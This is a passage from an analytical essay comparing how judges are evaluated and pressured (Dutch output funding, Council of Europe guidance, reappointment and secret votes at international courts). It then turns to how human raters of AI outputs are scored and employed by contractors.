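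Managers have a financial reason to do this. A court is paid for each case it finishes, so an adjournment takes up time without bringing in more money. If a judge holds a second one-hour hearing in the average rent case, the case takes 170 minutes instead of 110, and the court receives the same price. The average allows for some adjournments, so a court that adjourns as often as others breaks even, but every adjournment it avoids still saves it money. This puts pressure on decisions that belong to the judge, such as whether to hear one more witness.

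Haste could also become the standard. If judges throughout the country hurry, the next survey of working time will show fewer minutes per case, and the council could then lower the prices. Contini and colleagues note that the surveys had only limited influence on prices, which would weaken this effect.

The council pointed out that more than 70% of judges had not signed, and that some of those it met did not recognise the manifesto's description. Some of the judges who did not sign presumably disagreed with the manifesto, but others may have been too busy, or reluctant to criticise the people who assess them.

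More worryingly, the complaints surprised the council. It said it had seen no sign of such pressure in the visiting committees' reports or in research on overtime, except that conditions varied greatly between areas of law. Although an elaborate quality system had been running for years, the council learned only from an unofficial protest that a large share of judges thought quality was suffering. Perhaps the surveys included the wrong questions, or judges were less frank in an official exercise than in their own protest.

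### What the council changed

The council admitted that it had contributed to the problem by always insisting that courts balance their budgets at the agreed prices. From then on, if a court had tried everything else and could maintain quality only by running a deficit, the council would accept the deficit and defend it to the government.

The Raad voor de rechtspraak kept output funding. After a second round of visits, the Raad (2013) wrote in July that the pressure came from how courts applied the funding system, not from the system itself. It also valued the financial independence the system gave the judiciary to spend its budget as it saw fit. The Raad cut its central budgets to leave more for the courts, and its price agreement with the minister provided money to reduce workloads in 2014 and 2015. It also urged judges to ignore the financial consequences of their procedural decisions.

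The distinction between the system and its application is not very convincing, because managers whose budget depends on output will pay attention to output, and the council itself had pressed them to break even. Telling judges to ignore the money doesn't help much if the person who schedules their hearings can't ignore it. In criminal courts, some schedules left an average of 5% of working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week, for meetings, training and reflection.

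The promise to accept deficits is more useful, because it reduces what a manager loses when a judge takes longer. But the effects were evidently incomplete, since members of parliament were still asking about judges' concerns in the 2015–2016 session. The minister replied, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, that the council shared these concerns and had been urging court boards since 2013 to focus less one-sidedly on production.

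### Individual and collective targets

In principle, a collective target like the Dutch one should distort an individual's judgment much less than a personal target like the Spanish one. In a court of 50 judges, one who decides 10% more cases raises the court's output by only 0.2%, and the money goes into the court's budget. A Dutch judge therefore has almost no direct financial reason to rush cases, whereas a Spanish judge just short of the threshold can earn an extra 5% of six months' fixed pay by gaining a few more points.

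But this comparison leaves out the Dutch court board, which is responsible for the whole target, sees statistics for each judge and controls the hearing schedule. The board can therefore turn a collective target into 50 individual ones. Dutch judges may even be worse off in one respect, because they can't opt out of a schedule with too many cases, while a Spanish judge who thinks the bonus encourages bad work can forgo it and keep the fixed salary.

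Contini and colleagues may view the Dutch system more favourably partly because of whom they interviewed. Their account of how courts discuss their budgets draws on interviews with current and former court presidents, who had a real part in the negotiations. The judges who complained of pressure mostly had to work under whatever was agreed.

The evidence from the two countries also differs in kind. In Spain, researchers counted output and saw judges respond to thresholds, but learned little about whether decisions got worse. In the Netherlands, hundreds of judges said that quality was under pressure, but nobody compared their decisions with those of judges who had more time. This evidence does not establish that either system does more harm than the other.

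The Dutch experience is probably more relevant than the Spanish one for AI developers that buy ratings from contractors. A contractor that is paid for each finished rating has a reason to rush its raters, even if it pays them by the hour, and it controls their pace. To protect the raters, the developer would have to look at how the contractor schedules and assesses them, not only how it pays them.

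The Dutch council's main long-term remedy was to have judges write professional standards, including limits on how much work a hearing can contain before quality suffers. Judges were developing these standards by the 2015–2016 session. They could then point to an agreed limit instead of arguing with their managers one at a time. But a limit costs money under output funding. A court that hears six cases a day instead of eight finishes a quarter fewer, so the price per case has to rise by a third to keep its income the same. The council also intended the standards to inform funding, so the minister, who has to agree to the prices, has a strong interest in how generous the standards are.

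## The Council of Europe's rules for evaluating judges

Croatia, Spain and the Netherlands all belong to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council's advisory body of judges, the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), set out in *Opinion N° 17 (2014)* how a state can evaluate individual judges without making them less independent. The opinion is only advice, but later European guidance relies on it heavily.

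The CCJE worries mainly that judges whose promotion, pay or job depends on an evaluation may decide cases "in a way that may be thought to please the evaluators". It adds that this can happen even when the evaluators are judges, because colleagues and court presidents can also exert improper influence.

The rules that follow from this worry are based on experience and principle. The CCJE drew on its earlier opinions, other international standards, an expert's report and the states' answers to a questionnaire, but it did not test whether judges decide cases better or more freely under its rules. Its members are judges, so they know what evaluation is like but have an interest in keeping it lenient.

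### What the states were doing

Twenty-four states told the CCJE that they evaluated judges more or less formally, and nine said they had no formal system. Denmark, Luxembourg and Switzerland considered individual evaluation incompatible with judicial independence and held that only disciplinary proceedings may pass judgment on a judge's conduct. North Macedonia, as it is now called, thought evaluation could promote independence.

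States also disagreed about which measures threatened judges' independence. Spain argued that paying judges partly by the number of cases they decided respected their independence, but that assessing the quality of their work would endanger it. France and Germany thought that looking only at quantity might compromise independence.

Differences in judges' careers explain some of this. The Nordic countries and the United Kingdom appoint people who have already succeeded as lawyers, so they may see less need for formal evaluation than France or Spain, which appoint many judges soon after their legal education. Luxembourg promoted judges by seniority, so it had little need to compare their merits.

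The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), another Council of Europe body, surveyed 26 states for its *Guidelines on the evaluation of the quality of work of judges* (2025), adopted in December 2024. Luxembourg now evaluates judges every five years. Of the states that evaluate judges, only Luxembourg reported using no performance statistics. Denmark still reported that it does not evaluate judges individually.

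### Criteria and evaluators

The CCJE wants evaluators to rely mainly on qualitative criteria, such as legal knowledge, communication, diligence and integrity. They may also count cases, but relying heavily on the count creates false incentives, as the rushes in Croatia and the clustering in Spain suggest. In a survey of 19,136 judges in 30 countries by the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ, 2025), 16% still reported inappropriate pressure from court management to meet production targets, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European survey shows alarming threats to rule of law*.

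Evaluators who assess the quality of a judge's work risk marking the judge down for reaching the wrong result. The CCJE therefore tells them to look at a judge's methods and leave the legal merits to the appeal courts. For example, an evaluator can check whether a judgment answers the losing side's main argument without deciding whether that argument should have won.

Under the Council of Europe's rules, judges should do most of the evaluating, and justice ministries should stay out of it. Other professionals who know the courts well may advise but not decide. Utah's commission excludes sitting judges, which is contrary to these rules.

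Having judges evaluate other judges limits politicians' influence, but it can give a small group of judges power over the rest. Castillo Ortiz (2017), in *Councils of the Judiciary and Judges' Perceptions of Respect to Their Independence*, examined a 2014–15 survey in which 36% of responding Spanish judges said that their own judicial council had not respected their independence, compared with 3% in Belgium, Denmark and Poland. Judges chose whether to respond, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too large to ignore. Castillo Ortiz attributes such distrust to several causes in combination, including the council's powers and who controls it. As a partial remedy, the CCJE's rules allow a judge to ask for the replacement of an evaluator who could reasonably appear biased.

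The CCJE also warns against reporting results only as points or percentages, because bare numbers look more objective and certain than they are. It opposes permanent rankings for the same reason, and because moving one judge means re-ranking the others, but it accepts ranking the candidates for a particular vacancy. Written reasons also give a judge something specific to dispute or correct, such as a habit of ignoring the losing side's arguments, whereas it is hard to know how to respond to a score of 62.

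### Consequences and safeguards

The CCJE says evaluations should not determine judges' pay or pensions, because the money could influence their decisions at the expense of the people in court. Spain's bonus clearly breaches this rule. Sweden ties a very small part of judges' salaries to performance, with strict safeguards.

States should also keep evaluation separate from discipline. A judge can be slow or write badly without having done anything wrong, and security of tenure would mean little if a poor report were enough for dismissal. The CCJE allows dismissal for serious disciplinary or criminal breaches, or when the inevitable conclusion of an evaluation is that the judge can't or won't meet a minimum standard. Separation also encourages candor, since judges are unlikely to admit weaknesses to someone who may use the admission against them.

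But evaluators can't ignore misconduct they come across. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) reviewed Ukraine's new evaluation rules in its *Opinion on the Regulation on the Regular Evaluation of Judges* (2026). The opinion recommends that evaluators report serious errors or misconduct to the disciplinary body through a clearly defined channel. The disciplinary body then follows its own procedure.

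In practice, many states mix the two. CEPEJ received 48 replies to its survey, sometimes several from one state. Fifteen listed disciplinary measures as a possible outcome of evaluation, 20 listed further training and 31 listed promotion or career goals. More replies linked evaluation to careers than to training, although states generally say its purpose is to improve judges' work.

Judges should have immediate access to the evidence, a chance to comment and a right to challenge the result of their evaluation before an independent authority or a court. The more serious the possible consequences, the more these rights matter. Contractors who check raters on OpenAI projects work under nearly the opposite rule, because they must not explain their suspicions.

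The CCJE thinks regular evaluations give a fuller picture of a judge's work than occasional ones, but that very frequent ones would create an impression of constant supervision, which could endanger independence. Croatia's monthly checks look hard to reconcile with the second point, even though its full evaluations are much rarer.

Finally, evaluators should not blame judges for backlogs, staff shortages or bad administration. CEPEJ gives the example of a diligent judge who closes very many cases but still ends the period with more pending than at the start. The CCJE also wants courts to use evaluators' findings to improve working conditions. This is good advice for anyone who monitors AI overseers, because a run of poor evaluations may be due to an impossible workload.

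### Should reversals count against a judge?

In 2014 thirteen states, including Croatia, Poland and Spain, gave great weight to the number or percentage of a judge's decisions that a higher court had overturned. France and Germany disregarded reversals out of respect for judicial independence, unless the reversals revealed grave mistakes. The CCJE similarly objects to basing evaluations on reversals unless their number and manner clearly show that the judge lacks the necessary knowledge of law and procedure.

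Evaluators like the reversal rate because appeal judges study the case and give reasons, and do so to settle a dispute, not to grade a colleague. Vakilifathi and Kousser, in *Does Judicial Selection Affect Judicial Performance?*, call the rate an objective measure and use it to compare Arizona judges chosen in different ways.

Counting reversals could also discourage haste, because a judge under pressure to be quick would risk a worse evaluation by being careless. Petkun found that American appeals courts were more likely to reverse rulings made under deadline pressure, which suggests that reversals reflect haste to some extent.

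The effect, about four percentage points, is too small to see in one judge's record, because luck matters much more. If each of a judge's 20 appealed rulings has an independent 20% chance of reversal, the recorded rate will fall between 10% and 30% only about five times in six. Researchers comparing large groups of judges can average out much of this luck, but an evaluator looking at one judge can't.

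The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose two judges each decide 200 cases. Litigants appeal 20 of the first judge's decisions and win five, a reversal rate of 25%. The second judge explains decisions badly, so litigants appeal 60 and win nine, a rate of 15%. The second judge had more decisions reversed but has the lower rate, because so many of the extra appeals were hopeless. Counting reversals instead would rank these two judges correctly, but it would give judges a reason to favour whichever side is more likely to appeal if it loses, which will often be the side with more money.

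Even an accurate count of reversals would reward judges for guessing how the higher court will rule. Suppose a judge thinks a tenant should win a case on an unsettled point of law, but expects that a ruling for the tenant has a 60% chance of being overturned and a ruling for the landlord has a 20% chance. If reversals affect promotion, the judge has a reason to rule for the landlord.

If the higher court had already settled the point, the judge would normally have to follow that ruling, and a penalty for failing to do so would be easier to defend. On an open question, the judge's honest view is useful to the higher court because it may contain an argument the court had not considered. If lower judges instead try to predict the higher court's answer, their rulings only repeat what they expect it to say. Fewer rulings are then reversed, which makes the judges appear more accurate even though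 they have only become more conformist.

Some reversals don't reflect the quality of the judge's work. An official Iowa website for voters, Iowa JNC's *What about decisions reversed by a higher court?*, explains that the higher court may be ruling on an issue for the first time or clarifying an earlier opinion that the judge had followed.

Reversals may affect a judge's career even where no formal programme counts them. *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* lists being reversed rarely, if ever, as one way for a judge to get noticed for promotion. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, tested whether the people who choose US appeals judges reward a low reversal rate. They followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards, of whom 232 were promoted to an appeals court. A reversal rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 15% lower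 odds of promotion in a given year. For a judge with the average yearly chance of promotion, 0.64%, that would mean a chance of about 0.55%.

Politics mattered far more. A judge's odds of promotion were about eight times higher when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had appointed the judge. The link between reversals and promotion is fairly fragile, since it did not show up when Davidson and colleagues looked only at 2001 to 2012, though that period has far fewer promotions. Some judges' appeals go by chance to harsher panels, and they used this to try to separate bad judging from bad luck, but the result was too imprecise to distinguish the two.

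The study shows whom presidents promoted, but not whether any judge changed a decision to avoid reversal. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research with more direct evidence that ambition affects rulings. It found that appeals judges with a realistic chance of joining the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government more often while a seat was vacant, and that judges without such a chance did not. But the judges who had a chance seem to have been trying to win the president's favor, not to avoid reversal.

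The CCJE's exception for plain ignorance of the law is sensible, but to apply it, an evaluator must read the reversals and distinguish, for example, a judge who overlooked a statute from one who took the losing side of a real controversy. An evaluator who dislikes the judge's views may be tempted to call a disagreement an error, so the judge's right to see the evidence and challenge the result is especially important here. ODIHR would reduce this risk by limiting the exception to "manifest and clearly established legal error".

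A company that scored its reviewers by how often a senior colleague overruled them would face a similar problem. It could recheck a random sample of decisions, so the score would no longer depend on who complains. But reviewers would still have a reason to guess what the senior colleague thinks.

### What the 2024 guidelines add

CEPEJ's guidelines keep most of the CCJE's principles but give more detail on how to apply them. They allow evaluators to use the reversal rate as one criterion, provided that the evaluators analyse why the higher court overturned or changed the decisions. This is a little more permissive than the CCJE's position, and closer to what states do. According to 17 of the 48 replies, evaluators used the percentage of appealed judgments that were reversed or modified.

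The guidelines also pay more attention to the evaluators. CEPEJ found that judges tended to distrust how evaluators applied the criteria more than the criteria themselves. One Belgian respondent complained that one colleague might call a judge perfect while another would say the same judge met only minimal standards. Yet 62% of respondents said evaluators received no specific training, and 61% said evaluators were not themselves evaluated or monitored. CEPEJ recommends practical training in which evaluators compare their approaches and agree on benchmarks.

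A judge who misses a target should be able to explain why, and the evaluator must say whether the explanation is convincing. This protects the judge and can also expose a bad target. If ten judges give the same explanation, the target is probably the problem. Requiring a reply is better than only letting judges comment, because the evaluator can't ignore the explanation.

CEPEJ recommends formally evaluating judges every two to four years, though new judges could be evaluated yearly for their first three years. It also wants states to add informal feedback, such as peer review. In some Norwegian courts, judges film hearings and discuss one another's behaviour, including their body language. CEPEJ would keep the results of peer review confidential and exclude managers from the discussions, since judges are more likely to be frank if the discussion can't affect their careers.

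Evaluators should also gather views from lawyers, court staff and other court users. Court users who supply information must identify themselves, and the judge must receive their comments. This makes it much harder to smear a judge anonymously than in an American survey, but it also makes honest criticism riskier.

### Confidential results or published ones

Utah and the Council of Europe differ most sharply on whether to publish the results of judges' evaluations. The CCJE says states should publish the rules and methods of evaluation but, in principle, keep each judge's results confidential. Publishing the results could discredit a judge publicly, expose the judge to verbal or other attacks, and make it easier for outsiders to pressure the judge. The CCJE would also exclude the public's views of a judge from evaluations for promotion, because people may not know or understand enough about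 the judge's work.

Most European states keep judges' evaluation results private. In CEPEJ's survey, 84% of respondents said that their country did not disclose data on individual evaluations to the public. Georgia, North Macedonia, Portugal, Slovakia and Ukraine disclosed such data. ODIHR has since advised Ukraine to state in its rules that results will not be published. ODIHR's *Recommendations on Judicial Independence and Accountability* (2023) also advises against judicial councils discussing an individual judge's performance with other state bodies or the public.

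The American argument for publishing evaluations is that voters in states such as Utah decide whether judges stay in office, and they would have worse information if the evaluations were secret. Publication can also protect a judge, as it may have done for Justice Pohlman. In much of Europe, a judicial council decides on promotions, and it can read unpublished evaluations.

Each side's reasons are therefore fairly good for its own system. The European arrangement is better for frank feedback, and even Utah keeps its midterm reports from the public. But when evaluations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are doing their job. CEPEJ found that some states put almost every judge in the top category, whatever the quality of their work. Secrecy makes it easier for them to continue doing this.

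Nobody votes on whether a rater or reviewer keeps the job, so the main American argument for publishing individual results doesn't apply to them. But regulators and the public still need to know whether a company's checks on its overseers ever find problems. A court or a company could publish how many people received each grade, how many challenged their grade and how many of those challenges succeeded, without naming anyone.

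## European and international courts: published votes, reappointment and dissent

Even if a state keeps a judge's evaluation confidential, as the Council of Europe advises, publishing how each member of the court voted leaves the judge exposed, because whoever decides on the judge's next term can use the votes for a private evaluation. International courts are especially vulnerable because governments often make that decision and also appear before the court. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) reports that 17 of the 24 international courts active in 2014 let judges seek reappointment.

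### The judicial trilemma

In 2017 Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack described a "judicial trilemma", arguing that a court can have at most two of independence, accountability and transparency in full. By independence they mean decisional independence. Accountability means mainly that judges need reappointment to stay in office, and transparency means that outsiders can find out what position each judge took.

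The argument starts with a judge who wants another term and a government that decides whether to grant it. The government cares how a case turns out and can see how the judge votes. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of renewal after voting for the government and a 60% chance after voting against it. The judge then has a reason to favour the government even where the law doesn't. If another term is worth $B$ to the judge, the pressure is

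$$B\,(p_{\text{for}} - p_{\text{against}})$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of renewal after each vote. A court can bring the difference down to zero in two ways. If it hides the votes, the government can't respond to them, so the chance of renewal is the same either way, say 75%. If it makes terms non-renewable, both chances are zero.

A judge who doesn't want another term feels no pressure, but most international judges probably do want one, since so many serve second terms. Dunoff and Pollack claim that the combination of published votes and reappointment is a standing threat to judges' independence, though not that judges under pressure necessarily give in.

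The four courts they studied have made different choices:

| Court | Term | Individual votes | What the court mainly gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | 9 years, single | Published | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years, renewable | Published | Some independence |
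| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | 4 years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has the combination that Dunoff and Pollack warn about. Hermansen and Naurin cite a 2005 study by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo as evidence that its judges follow the preferences of those who appoint them. But that alone doesn't show that judges do so to win another term, since governments may appoint people who already agree with them.

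### Secret votes in Luxembourg

Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, have served six-year renewable terms since the court's founding treaty of 1951. During the negotiations, the Belgian delegate Fernand Muûls objected that France's proposal would put judges at the mercy of ministers, and he asked unsuccessfully for nine-year terms. The negotiators also rejected published dissents, a possibility raised by the Dutch delegation. According to Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's statute for France, they created the post of Advocate General partly to make up for the lack of published dissents. An Advocate General studies the case and publishes a non-binding opinion before the judges decide.

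The court issues a single judgment and doesn't even reveal how many judges agreed with it. Leaving out only the names would not protect the judges when the court is unanimous, because if it announced a 5–0 vote against a government, everyone would know how all five had voted.

In the published version of their study, Hermansen and Naurin (2026) conclude that secret voting does not protect judges from losing their posts for ideological reasons. Their 2023 draft covers all 248 potential reappointments between 1952 and 2020. Judges were significantly less likely to stay when a change of government had increased the ideological distance between the government that appointed them and the one deciding on renewal. Governments apparently guess judges' views from which government first appointed them.

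This is strong evidence against the idea that secrecy keeps politics out of reappointment, but weaker evidence against the trilemma. If, for example, a change of government cuts a judge's chance of renewal from 80% to 60%, but the new government can't see the votes, the chance is 60% however the judge votes. The judge therefore gains nothing by voting to please the government, and may lose the job unfairly but still decide every case freely. Over time, though, governments can change the court's views by replacing its members, and a judge could still try to impress a new government in speeches or articles.

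Hermansen and Naurin also found that governments can assess a judge's work without seeing any votes, because the court publishes who does what, including which judge drafted each judgment. Judges who had held many influential positions were more likely to be reappointed, but only where the court chose selectively who held them. Where it filled the positions by routine or at random, holding them made no difference, presumably because a replacement would have been just as likely to get them.

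A government can reward a judge whom colleagues trust with important work without knowing how that judge voted, which usefully separates effort from outcome. But this gives the court's leaders more power, because a judge who needs a good record to win another term has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever assigns the work.

### Single terms in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints against the states of the Council of Europe. It has one judge from each state, who sits in cases against that state. The court publishes votes and separate opinions. Until 2010, terms were renewable, so a judge who wanted another term had to rule in cases against the government that would decide whether to renominate them.

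In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Voeten (2008) used a new dataset of the court's dissents to look for bias. He found no evidence that judges systematically favoured countries for cultural or geopolitical reasons, but some evidence that career insecurity made them more likely to side with their own governments.

However, loyal judges may already have been loyal when they were appointed. Voeten's earlier study, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, used dissents to estimate each judge's position and found that the main disagreement was between activism and restraint. Neither the judges' legal cultures nor their home countries' human rights records explained the differences. If governments choose judges partly for their restraint, some of those judges will side with their home government without considering reappointment.

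A 2010 reform made it easier to separate the two explanations. Protocol 14, an amendment to the European Convention on Human Rights, replaced renewable terms with single nine-year terms, and the change applied immediately to judges already on the court. Governments had chosen these judges under the old rules, so a change in selection could not explain a change in their votes. Øyvind Stiansen found that judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly after the reform. Hermansen and Naurin take this as evidence that the favouritism had been strategic.

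This is the best evidence that reappointment affects judges' votes, but the reform lengthened judges' terms as well as ending renewal, and judges with longer terms have less reason to worry about their next job. Some of the original favouritism may also have been sincere. A judge from the country concerned knows its law and may see a good reason for a rule that puzzles the other judges, and ending renewal would not change that.

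Single terms also seem to have affected what judges write. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges wrote more separate opinions after the change to single terms. More of these opinions criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their states on how to fix it. The rise in separate opinions could have many causes, including new judges with different habits, but the shift from defending the home state to criticising it is harder to explain without the change in terms.

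### The World Trade Organization: when anonymity failed

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. It was designed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. Any individual opinion in their report is anonymous, but appointments and reappointments need consensus among the WTO's member governments, so a single government can block them.

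In May 2016 the United States refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member. It didn't need to know how he had voted, because it could object to specific reports he had helped write, which it said went well beyond what was necessary to settle the disputes. It also objected to questions he had asked at hearings, which a rule keeping opinions anonymous could not conceal.

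Even when votes are secret, a government can put pressure on every member of a panel by holding them all responsible for its report, because each vote may change the result. Suppose the other judges are each equally likely to vote either way. On a panel of three, the other two split half the time, and the third judge's vote then decides the case. Secrecy therefore removes only half of the pressure that a published vote would create. On a panel of fifteen, the size of the Luxembourg court's Grand Chamber, the other fourteen split evenly about 21% of the time, so secrecy removes nearly four-fifths of the pressure. Secrecy gives judges on small panels little protection, and almost none if outsiders know that the judges nearly always agree.

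The United States had an argument for its veto. Governments can't easily overturn the Appellate Body's interpretation of a trade agreement, because changing the text requires very broad agreement, so a government that thinks the members are exceeding their authority has few other ways to object. But a member who wants a second term will conclude that it is dangerous to annoy any powerful country, even with a ruling that stays within the member's authority.

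The United States later blocked all new appointments to the Appellate Body, which in December 2019 fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

### The price of dissent among colleagues

Even judges who have nothing to fear from a government may keep a disagreement to themselves. Federal appeals judges in the United States have life tenure and publish their votes, so on Dunoff and Pollack's account they should be free to dissent. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, himself an appeals judge, studied why these judges sometimes join an opinion they disagree with, a tendency they called "dissent aversion".

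They reasoned that a dissent takes time to write and annoys colleagues, who have to answer it. In data from the federal appeals courts, they found that judges dissented less where caseloads were heavier and more where a circuit's judges were further apart ideologically. Majority opinions were longer when there was a dissent, which fits the idea that dissenters make work for their colleagues. Later courts rarely cited the dissents, so dissenters usually gained little influence.

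They also found more dissents in circuits with more judges, where any two judges sit together less often and have less reason to protect the relationship. If panels of three are drawn at random, a judge in a circuit of six will sit with a given colleague in 40% of their cases, compared with about 7% in a circuit of 29. The explanation is plausible, but large circuits also differ from small ones in other ways, and a comparison between circuits can't rule all of these out.

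Dissenting doesn't appear to help a judge's career either. Hermansen and Naurin cite a study by Choi, Gulati and Posner, which found that US trial judges were no more likely to be promoted to an appeals court if they dissented more or if other judges cited their dissents more often.

A unanimous published judgment is therefore weak evidence that the judges agreed. Single terms don't change this, because a judge still has to work with the same colleagues for nine years. Secret votes may help a little, because a judge in Luxembourg can disagree in the deliberations without embarrassing the majority in public.

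### What secrecy and single terms cost

Secret votes protect lazy judges as well as brave ones, because an outsider can't tell whether a judge argued hard over a case or skipped the file and joined the majority. The EU court in Luxembourg partly solves this by naming the judge who drafted each judgment, but that doesn't show how carefully the other judges on the panel worked.

Readers also don't see the outvoted judges' arguments, which a lawyer with a similar case could use and a later court might come to prefer. The Advocate General's opinion is only a partial substitute, because the Advocate General writes it before the judgment and so can't point out a mistake in the majority's reasoning.

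Some lawyers think the loss is worth it. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, thought visible disagreement weakened a court's authority. Gleider Hernández makes a related point about international courts in a reply to Dunoff and Pollack, which de Búrca (2017) summarises in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*. He would add the court's collective authority as a fourth value, making the trilemma a quadrangle. A new court that depends on governments to carry out its rulings may well need to appear united, whether or not its judges need protection.

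Hernández also thinks that Dunoff and Pollack rely too heavily on American ideas about judges, and he warns against taking their interviews at face value. Dunoff and Pollack spoke to 13 current and six former judges, along with court officials. Judges have an interest in describing their own court's arrangements as good for independence. The Strasbourg reform is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what judges say about themselves.

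Single terms have a different weakness, because judges still need something to do afterwards. A judge elected at 45 leaves Strasbourg at 54. Stiansen points out in a conference paper, *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, that governments may reward loyal judges with other posts. The fall in favouritism after 2010 suggests that the prospect of another post is a weaker inducement than reappointment, perhaps because the post is uncertain and a different government may be in power by then. A state could weaken the inducement further by choosing judges near the end of their careers, paying them a good pension or barring them from government jobs for a few years after they leave.

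Ending renewal also removes the easiest way to get rid of a bad judge. In Strasbourg, the other judges can dismiss a colleague by a two-thirds majority, but only if that judge no longer meets the conditions for office. A judge who is slow or careless will probably stay for the full nine years.

Very long terms may give governments more reason to force judges out. Guim (2017) argues in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* that a government gains little by forcing out a judge who will soon leave anyway, but much more by forcing out one who would otherwise serve for life. His reply refers to Ecuador, where Congress removed the judges of the Supreme Court in 2004. By this argument, a single term of moderate length is safer than life tenure wherever a government can break the rules without consequences.

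If whoever controls the renewal of judges' terms has a stake in the cases, a court should either hide individual votes from them or end renewal. Hiding votes works best when panels are large and nobody can guess the votes from the result. Ending renewal is more reliable and lets the public read dissents, but the court then needs another way to deal with poor work.

A court that keeps renewable terms could also wait until a judge has left before publishing that judge's votes and dissents. Readers would get the missing arguments a few years late, but the government could not use the votes and dissents to decide whether to reappoint the judge. The government could still use them to decide whether to reward the judge with another job, so a judge with twenty years of working life left would have less protection than one about to retire.

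## Raters: quality scores for the people who label AI outputs

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term, so nobody can influence their votes by threatening not to reappoint them. Most people who rate AI outputs have no such protection. They may not know whether they will have work next week, which can depend on the quality scores their ratings receive.

### One rating task and its checks

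The checks start before a rater sees any real work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to write and compare outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, ranked outputs by quality and wrote their own answers to prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

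A rater who passes gets instructions. Under the guide for OpenAI's Project Lily, which Cox saw, replies should be written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two careful raters could easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. The rater then scores several replies to a user's prompt, passing on anything that raises a safety concern or contains personal information.

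Software may time this work. Some of the tasks may be gold questions, which are test items with known answers that the company mixes unannounced into the ordinary work. For example, it could include a pair of replies, one of which gets a sum wrong, and check which the rater prefers. One worker at Telus, a contractor that supplies raters for Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Telus scores raters every week using "quality control" tasks, which probably work in much the same way.

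The company can give the same comparison to several raters and calculate an agreement score, which measures how often a rater's answers match other people's. It can also have an auditor recheck a sample of the finished work. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a project to label chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, inspectors accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Raters who do badly may have to retake a test or leave the project.

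The labels left after the checks become training data. The checks affect this data both by removing some labels and by showing the remaining raters which answers are safe to give.

Gold questions are the best of these checks when the answer is known, because they don't depend on what other raters think. But they need large samples. A worker on Google projects in Texas described a 97% accuracy target. If a company applied that target to 20 gold questions a week, a rater would fail after a single mistake, and one who is truly 97% accurate would fail in about 46% of weeks. When the question is which of two sound replies is warmer, the "known" answer is only the test writer's opinion.

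### Who employs raters

AI developers buy much of this work from other companies. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, linked Amazon to 18 suppliers of data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Some suppliers are outsourcing firms with their own staff or contract workers, and others are online platforms that hand out work by the project or task. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers, spread across seven to ten contractors.

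One of those contractors is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. According to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. Some of them are employed by one of at least seven staffing firms below GlobalLogic.

In February 2025 GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of Google "super-raters" and had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The union complained to the federal labour board that, after the survey, GlobalLogic banned discussion of pay in its online social channels and fired him for breaking the ban. Google replied that the workers "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Alphabet is Google's parent company), and that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately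 comment, and later declined to comment to The Nation.

Google's spending affects how contractors treat raters, even if Google is right about who legally employs them. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the head of all the contractor's rating work for Google had warned staff that their jobs depended on working faster, because the contractor had not yet secured the project. Dutch court managers similarly pressed judges for output because the courts' budgets depended on it.

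The raters in the survey had spent a median of one year with their current employer, whereas a judge in Utah normally serves six years before facing the voters. About 31% said that a company had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform, lost three months' work over an unspecified breach of its guidelines, until a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that software had flagged them for no good reason.

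The respondents may be unrepresentative. The union tested the survey on its own members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer.

Higher pay does not bring job security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes experts who earn $150 an hour or more but remain easy to replace. In Hendrix's interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), Posada argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

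### Working against the clock

A company that pays by the hour needs a way to tell whether people are working. Brad Salomons, a former government employee who began online AI training work in late 2025, didn't mind software recording his hours, but he objected to its productivity score, which treated mouse movement as work. If the score fell below 65%, the company might restrict his access to tasks.

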